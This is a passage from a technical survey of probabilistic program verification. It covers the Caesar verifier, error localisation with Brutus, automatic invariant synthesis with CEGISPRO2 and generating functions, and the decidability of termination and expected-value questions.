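Finite unrolling is the only one of these that needs no guess. It follows the loop for a fixed number of iterations and, for wp, counts all unfinished runs as 0. Suppose someone claims that the coin loop gives at most 0.6 heads on average. The value from section 1 for up to three tosses, ½, is too low to refute this, but the value for up to four, 11/16 (about 0.69), shows that the claim is false.

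Caesar allows the other combinations. A user can put an `@invariant` on a wp loop in a proc, which is the faulty rule that accepts y + 1 + 2^y. Caesar now warns about such cases and reports whether a proof or a refutation would be sound. RWTH Aachen's *Tool Paper at CAV 2026* lists stronger checks of this kind among the newer features. These checks are important because anyone used to ordinary verifiers can easily make this mistake.

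### Sending the program to Storm

If a program has finitely many states, the user can skip the proof rules. Caesar translates a subset of HeyVL, including loops, into a Markov decision process, a model that lists states, choices and probabilities. The model checker Storm then calculates the expected value. The translation ignores invariants in the program, so a wrong invariant cannot affect the answer.

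Storm is useful even for someone who wants a general proof, because running it on a small instance can show whether a bound is worth trying to prove.

### Verified, not verified, unknown

Caesar gives one of three verdicts. "Verified" means Z3 has proved all the conditions, which establishes the claim if the combination of rules is sound and the user's axioms are true.

"Not verified" means that at least one condition failed. Z3 often supplies a counterexample, a starting state in which the inequality is false. For the guess c + 1, that could be c = 0 with cont true, where one iteration gives 1.5 instead of at most 1. This counterexample refutes the guess but not the bound, which is true. "Not verified" means "false" only for the refuting combinations in the table, and users who read it that way in other cases will look for bugs that do not exist.

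"Unknown" means that Z3 could not decide. This can happen with functions such as exponentials, and encoding the function differently sometimes helps. For linear programs with linear bounds and guesses, the checks for unrolling, Park induction and k-induction are always decidable.

### Finding the part that failed

A counterexample state alone is not much help, because the error may depend on several runs at once. Schröer, Haase and Katoen therefore built Brutus, the slicing component mentioned in section 1, which they describe in *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025).

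One example program tosses two fair coins, b0 and b1, and sets r = b0 + 2·b1. The claim is that r is at least 2 with probability at most 1/3. Two runs reach r ≥ 2, each with probability 1/4, so the true probability is 1/2. Neither run alone would exceed the bound, so Brutus keeps both. It removes the assignment b1 := 0, which does not contribute to the error.

Internally, Brutus gives each removable statement an on/off switch and has Z3 search for a small set of statements that still produces the failure. It removes only statements whose removal cannot create new errors, so any error in the smaller program is also in the original. For Park induction, the remaining statements show which of three things went wrong:

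- The claimed bound does not follow from the invariant.
- The invariant is not inductive.
- The invariant does not fit the post when the loop ends.

Slicing also works on successful proofs. With the better guess for the coin loop, Caesar verifies the bound and adds the hint "While loop could be an if statement". A single toss adds at most one head, so a program that tossed the coin only once would satisfy the same bound.

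The same hint can expose a real bug, though it looks pedantic for the coin loop. Reservoir sampling picks one of n items from a stream, each with probability 1/n. Item i replaces the current choice with probability 1/i. A faulty version uses 1/n instead. Every item's probability is still at most 1/n, so the upper bound verifies. But with ten items, about 35% of runs pick nothing (0.9^10). The hint shows that the proof didn't need the loop, which suggests that the claim is too weak. Checking a matching lower bound would have caught the bug directly.

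The team tested Brutus on 16 programs that fail and 30 proofs that succeed. For failures, the search usually took less than 20 milliseconds. The first result was already as small as possible in 10 of the 16 cases, and guaranteeing the smallest one added at most 20 milliseconds. For successful proofs, which were harder, the fastest method never took more than 105 milliseconds, but it removed nothing in 13 of the 30 cases. The method that always looks for the smallest result sometimes hit the 30-second limit.

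Error localization also needs a definite counterexample from Z3, so it cannot help with an "unknown" verdict. These tests measured speed and size, but not whether people repair their proofs faster.

### How well Caesar performs

The main measurements are still those from 2023. Schröer and colleagues ran Caesar on 41 verification tasks from the literature, including communication protocols, randomized algorithms and random walks. The files were 19 to 270 lines long. Apart from the one timeout at k = 23, Caesar took 0.2 seconds on average and 2.3 seconds at most. It finished 33 tasks within a tenth of a second.

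These times start once the file is complete, with the invariant already in it. They exclude the time a person needs to find the invariant, which could easily be hours for a new program. The tasks also came from papers about proof rules, so somebody had usually worked out a suitable argument beforehand.

The results also provide little evidence about large programs. A front end generated 35 of the 41 files from shorter annotated programs, so many of the lines encode the proof rule instead of the program. The longest file, at 270 lines, was the one that timed out.

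Later case studies are more varied. For Rabin's protocol from section 1, Caesar can refute false bounds by unrolling, or prove the exact probability of success by combining rules. A 2025 thesis at the University of Twente proved bounds for the packet protocol that hold for any number of packets and attempts.

Enea, Majumdar and two co-authors (2026) developed a new termination rule for randomized distributed algorithms and encoded it in HeyVL. Schröer and colleagues report that the four used it to show that Ben-Or's consensus protocol, in which computers toss coins to help them reach agreement, ends almost surely. The proof assumes a weakly fair scheduler, which roughly means that no computer ready to act has to wait for ever. None of the four developed Caesar, so this is decent evidence that other researchers can add their own rules, which was the purpose of HeyVL.

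Caesar has also been used in teaching, in a lecture course in 2024 and 2025 with about 80 students each time, and at the 2025 summer school. Students said informally that the editor extension helped them learn the concepts and that the error messages helped them understand failed proofs. This feedback is encouraging, but nobody compared these students with others who used a different tool or none.

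The 2026 paper contains no new performance comparison. It cites the lack of standard test problems and notes that running time depends heavily on the program, the claim and the proof rule.

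## Finding invariants automatically, and what no tool can decide

Caesar usually checks an invariant in a fraction of a second, but someone has to supply the invariant. *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants* (Batz, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced CEGISPRO2, a tool that searches for invariants automatically and shares four authors with Caesar. It works on single loops with whole-number variables and linear arithmetic.

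### The search loop of CEGISPRO2

To prove an upper bound, the tool needs an expectation I that passes the Park induction check, Φ(I) ≤ I, and lies below the claimed bound at the start. The search goes like this:

1. Choose a template, which is an expectation with unknown coefficients.
2. Pick values for the coefficients. This gives a candidate.
3. Ask Z3 whether the candidate meets all the conditions in every state. If it does, the search is over.
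4. Otherwise Z3 returns a state in which a condition fails. Put the numbers of that state into the template, add the resulting inequality to a list, and go back to step 2, where the new coefficients must satisfy the whole list.

In step 4 the program variables are plain numbers, so only the coefficients are unknown and the inequality is linear in them. Solvers are very good at such systems. If no coefficients satisfy the list, the template contains no suitable invariant and the tool moves on to a finer template.

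Neighbouring states tend to give almost the same inequality, which wastes a round. CEGISPRO2 therefore prioritises counterexamples far from the previous one.

### A protocol with 80 million states

Batz and colleagues use a version of the packet protocol from section 3 as their running example. It sends 8 million packets over a channel that loses 0.1% of them, and it aborts after 10 losses in a row.

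```
fail := 0
sent := 0
while sent < 8000000 and fail < 10:
    with probability 0.999:   fail := 0;  sent := sent + 1
    otherwise:                fail := fail + 1
```

A model checker that lists the states one by one would have to deal with about 80 million of them, one for each combination of sent and fail. CEGISPRO2 works on the program text instead. Suppose the claim is that the transmission fails with probability at most 0.9. The first template is

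α·sent + β·fail + γ while the loop runs, 1 if fail = 10, and 0 if all packets have arrived.

The first candidate sets all three coefficients to 0. Z3 rejects it with the state sent = 7,999,999 and fail = 9. One more loss there means failure, so one iteration gives 0.001, but the candidate gives 0. The first inequality is therefore

0.001 ≤ 7,999,999·α + 9·β + γ

After six such inequalities the tool finds an invariant. While the loop runs, it is

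0.9 − (9/80,000,000)·sent + (79,991/720,000,000)·fail

At the start, both variables are 0 and the value is 0.9, which proves the claim.

The bound is true but absurdly weak. A given packet causes a failure only if all 10 attempts are lost, which has probability 0.001^10 = 10^−30. For 8 million packets, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − 10^−30)^8,000,000 ≈ 8,000,000 · 10^−30 = 8 · 10^−24

or about 8 in 10^24. Yet Batz and colleagues report that this template cannot even prove a bound of 0.8.

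This is because a linear template adds the same amount β for every loss. After nine losses the value has to be about 0.001, so β must be about 0.00011. The first loss then also adds 0.00011, although it hardly changes the actual risk. Each packet has a 0.1% chance of causing that first loss, so the template must add about 0.00000011 per packet. Over 8 million packets this comes to about 0.89, and no choice of coefficients gets much below that.

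Finer templates split the states into regions, for instance at sent = 4,000,000, and give each region its own coefficients. In the experiments, CEGISPRO2 created the regions automatically. On a larger version of the protocol, with 1% loss and about 10 billion states, it proved three increasingly tight bounds in 11, 54 and 56 seconds, using around 20 regions each time. It also proved a bound of 0.05 for a whole family of protocols at once, those with up to 8 million packets and a limit of at least 5 losses in a row.

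If a loop has finitely many states, some template is always fine enough, because in the worst case each state can have its own region. A loop with infinitely many states may have no piecewise linear invariant, even when the claimed bound is true.

### How CEGISPRO2 compares with other tools

Batz and colleagues compared CEGISPRO2 with three other tools. The model checker Storm ran out of memory or time on most of the large finite-state programs, including the protocol, while CEGISPRO2 solved many of them in under a minute. CEGISPRO2's running time depends heavily on how sharp the bound is. On one loop with about a trillion states, it took 1 second for the loosest bound and 4,933 seconds for the sharpest.

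One simple-looking program repeatedly tosses a fair coin to decide which of two counters to increase, until one of them reaches 1,000. Storm handled the program's million states in 11 seconds, while CEGISPRO2 found nothing in two hours. Batz and colleagues do not know whether better refinement would help or whether piecewise linear functions are a poor fit for this program.

Absynth, which specialises in upper bounds on expected running times, was usually faster than CEGISPRO2. Their bounds were often equally tight, but CEGISPRO2's were sometimes much tighter. For the coupon collector problem with five coupons, Absynth's bound was 50 iterations, while CEGISPRO2's was about 12.4, which is the exact average of 11.4 plus one for the final check of the loop condition.

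The third tool, Exist, learns its guesses from sample runs. CEGISPRO2 was faster on 30 of 32 benchmarks, often by a factor of several hundred. But in this comparison both tools searched only for guesses with I ≤ Φ(I), which may not be lower bounds (see section 3). CEGISPRO2 can also check the missing conditions, which are a finite expected running time and a bounded average change. It takes longer with these checks, and it failed on some benchmarks, mostly because no suitable guess with a bounded average change existed.

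### Push-button tools for narrower classes

Other tools avoid the search for a template by restricting the programs they accept. One of them, the termination tool Amber from section 1, handles loops whose variables change by polynomial expressions and works without help from the user.

A different approach uses the generating functions from section 1, power series whose coefficients are probabilities. For the coin loop, with the exponent of C standing for the number of heads, the series is

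1/2 + C/4 + C²/8 + … = 1/(2 − C)

The infinite list of probabilities is now a short fraction that software can manipulate. The tool Prodigy uses such fractions for the equivalence check from section 1. The user still has to supply the loop-free program, which serves as the invariant.

In *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026), Haase, Batz and colleagues also automated the guess. Their invariants give the average number of times the program visits each state at the top of the loop. In the coin loop, the average number of visits with k heads is 1/2^k while the loop is still running and 1/2^(k+1) when it has just stopped. The loop visits its final state only once, so the second number is also the probability of ending with k heads.

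These averages satisfy a simple equation: the visits to a state are the starts in that state plus the arrivals from one more iteration. The tool writes the unknown averages as a fraction with unknown coefficients, puts the fraction into the equation and solves for the coefficients. If X marks the states in which the loop is still running, the answer for the coin loop is

(1 + 2X)/(2 − C)

Leaving out the part with X gives 1/(2 − C), the distribution from above. Setting both X and C to 1 gives 3, the average total number of visits. Because this number is finite, the tool has also proved that the expected running time is finite.

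The method gives exact answers, but only for a small language. The loop condition must compare one variable with a constant, and the loop body cannot compare two variables with each other. The method also needs an invariant that is a fraction of polynomials. The search tries larger and larger fractions, so in theory it will eventually reach the invariant's form if one exists. The tool must then check that no coefficient of the fraction's series is negative, since a state cannot have a negative number of visits. Nobody knows an algorithm that decides this for every fraction, so Haase and colleagues use simple tests that can miss valid answers.

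### Language models, and what Caesar has integrated

Language models are an obvious source of guesses, because a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to reject it. This already works for ordinary programs. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models propose loop invariants and tested directly whether each one helped to prove the target claim. On 866 test problems, it consistently outperformed earlier verifiers based on language models. Training on examples helped, as did drawing several proposals and keeping the best. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

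Comparable work on the numerical invariants of probabilistic programs is hard to find. The task is stricter in some ways, because a true bound can still fail the check, as c + 1 did in section 3. But Caesar would supply a counterexample state for the next attempt, as Z3 does for CEGISPRO2. A language model could safely propose invariants for upper bounds this way, but not axioms, which Caesar does not check.

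None of this is part of Caesar yet. Schröer and colleagues' 2026 paper lists invariant synthesis as future work, both by established methods and with language models, and it remains so despite the prototypes from VeriProb. They also suggest connecting specialised analysis tools to Caesar, as they did with Storm. For now, users write the invariants themselves. For example, *Highly Incremental* (2026), which turns many kinds of questions about programs into questions about expected rewards, used Caesar to verify its example bounds with handwritten invariants.

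### Writing an invariant, checking it and finding it

Better tools will find more invariants, but every tool has limits. There are three separate questions: whether a suitable invariant can be written down, whether a computer can check it, and whether a computer can find it.

Writing it down is always possible in principle, as *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* proved for the expectation language described in section 1. The language can express even numbers that no program variable can hold, such as √2, which is the supremum of all fractions x with x² < 2. Such numbers do occur, since the probability that a simple program ends can be irrational.

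The proof encodes each finite run of a program as a single number and uses a supremum to add up the contributions of more and more runs. An algorithm can carry out this construction for any program and any post in the language. That leaves one inequality to prove, between the claimed bound and the constructed expression. Logicians call such a method relatively complete, and the standard logic for ordinary programs has the same property. In practice the constructed expression is of little use, because it describes all the program's runs and is no easier to understand than the loop itself.

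Checking is harder, because a computer can decide these inequalities only in restricted cases. The most important case, mentioned in section 3, is a linear program with piecewise linear expectations. One iteration of such a program turns a piecewise linear guess into another piecewise linear function. Comparing the two means checking linear inequalities, which Z3 can always decide. If the program multiplies variables with each other, or the guess contains suprema, Z3 may fail to reach an answer.

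If checking invariants were decidable for the whole language, a computer could also find them by trying every expression in turn, shortest first, though this would be hopelessly slow. The exact expected value is itself an inductive invariant and appears somewhere in the list, so the search would succeed for every true upper bound. The next results show that no such algorithm exists.

### How hard the general questions are

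Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, determined exactly how far these questions are from being decidable. They count the alternating quantifiers, "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀), needed to state a question in terms of things a computer can check. The question whether an ordinary program halts on a given input needs only one, since it asks whether there is a number of steps after which the program has halted. No algorithm can answer it in every case, but if the answer is yes, running the program will eventually confirm it.

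In the table, q is a fixed fraction and the programs make random choices but no others.

| Question | Quantifiers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expected value greater than q? | ∃ | Σ⁰₁ |
| Is the expected value less than q? | ∃∀ | Σ⁰₂ |
| Is the expected value exactly q? | ∀∃ | Π⁰₂ |
| Does the program end almost surely on one input? | ∀∃ | Π⁰₂ |
| Does it end almost surely on all inputs? | ∀∃ | Π⁰₂ |
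| Is the expected running time finite on one input? | ∃∀ | Σ⁰₂ |
| Is the expected running time finite on all inputs? | ∀∃∀ | Π⁰₃ |

Kaminski and Katoen proved that each question is as hard as any other in its class, so no reformulation can use fewer quantifiers.

Lower bounds are the easiest to prove because the expected value is a sum over finished runs, with nothing subtracted. If the expected value is greater than q, the finite unrolling from section 3 will therefore give a sum above q once the number of iterations n is large enough.

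The same procedure cannot confirm upper bounds. After any amount of time, some runs may still be unfinished, and even a very unlikely run can add a lot to the sum if its final value is large enough. Confirming that the expected value is below q would require knowing that the sum stays below q by some fixed margin for every n.

Kaminski and Katoen turned this into a proof by constructing a probabilistic program from any ordinary program Q, whose possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probabilistic program picks an input i with probability 1/2^(i+1) and a number of steps k with probability 1/2^(k+1). If Q halts on input i after exactly k steps, it returns 2^(k+1), and otherwise it returns 0. The returned value cancels the probability of k, so each input on which Q halts adds 1/2^(i+1) to the expected value. The total is 1 if Q halts on every input and less than 1 if it does not.

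A method that could confirm every true upper bound would therefore also detect every program that runs forever on some input, which is impossible. The probabilistic program in this construction always ends with probability one, so the obstacle is that its results have no upper limit. If a program ends almost surely and the post is at most 1, as it is for probabilities, the unfinished runs can add no more than their own probability, which shrinks to zero. A computer can then approach the value from both sides.

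This also rules out a complete proof system for upper bounds. If every true upper bound had a proof that a computer could check, a computer could eventually confirm any true bound by searching through all possible proofs. So whatever sound rules Caesar might add, some true upper bounds will remain unprovable in it.

Finite unrolling, however, will eventually refute any false upper bound, because the claim "at most q" is false exactly when the expected value is greater than q.

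Almost-sure termination is no harder to decide for all inputs than for one, but a finite expected running time is. This difference looks odd at first, but the quantifiers explain it. Almost-sure termination on one input means that for every margin, however small, there is a number of steps after which the program has ended with probability at least 1 minus that margin. Asking about all inputs puts another "for all" in front, which merges with the one already there. A finite expected running time means that there is a limit which the average never exceeds. Asking about all inputs puts a "for all" before this "there is", which adds a level of difficulty.

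### Adding choices that are not random

Some programs also contain nondeterministic choices, which have no assigned probabilities. A typical example is the order in which several computers take turns. HeyVL allows such choices, and a termination claim then has to hold for every scheduler, meaning every way of making those choices.

According to Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, almost-sure termination stays in the same class even with these choices, but deciding whether the expected running time is finite for every scheduler becomes far harder. They proved that this second problem lies beyond every class of the kind in the table. Stating it requires a quantifier over infinite objects, such as entire schedules, which no number of quantifiers over ordinary numbers can replace.

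Their main example is a game in which a scheduler can choose how often to take a risk. After n risks, the game is still going with probability 1/2^(n+1). If it is, it needs more than 4^n further steps, so these runs alone add at least 2^(n−1) steps to the average. The average is finite for each scheduler, but taking more risks can make it arbitrarily large.

Distance rules like Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's from section 3 cannot prove this, because the distance at the start would have to be larger than 2^(n−1) for every n, which is impossible for a real number. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana instead use infinite ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past all the finite numbers. They proved that the resulting rule works for every program with this property, after an algorithm rewrites the program so that each random choice either continues or stops with probability ½. Somebody must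 still find the right ordinals.
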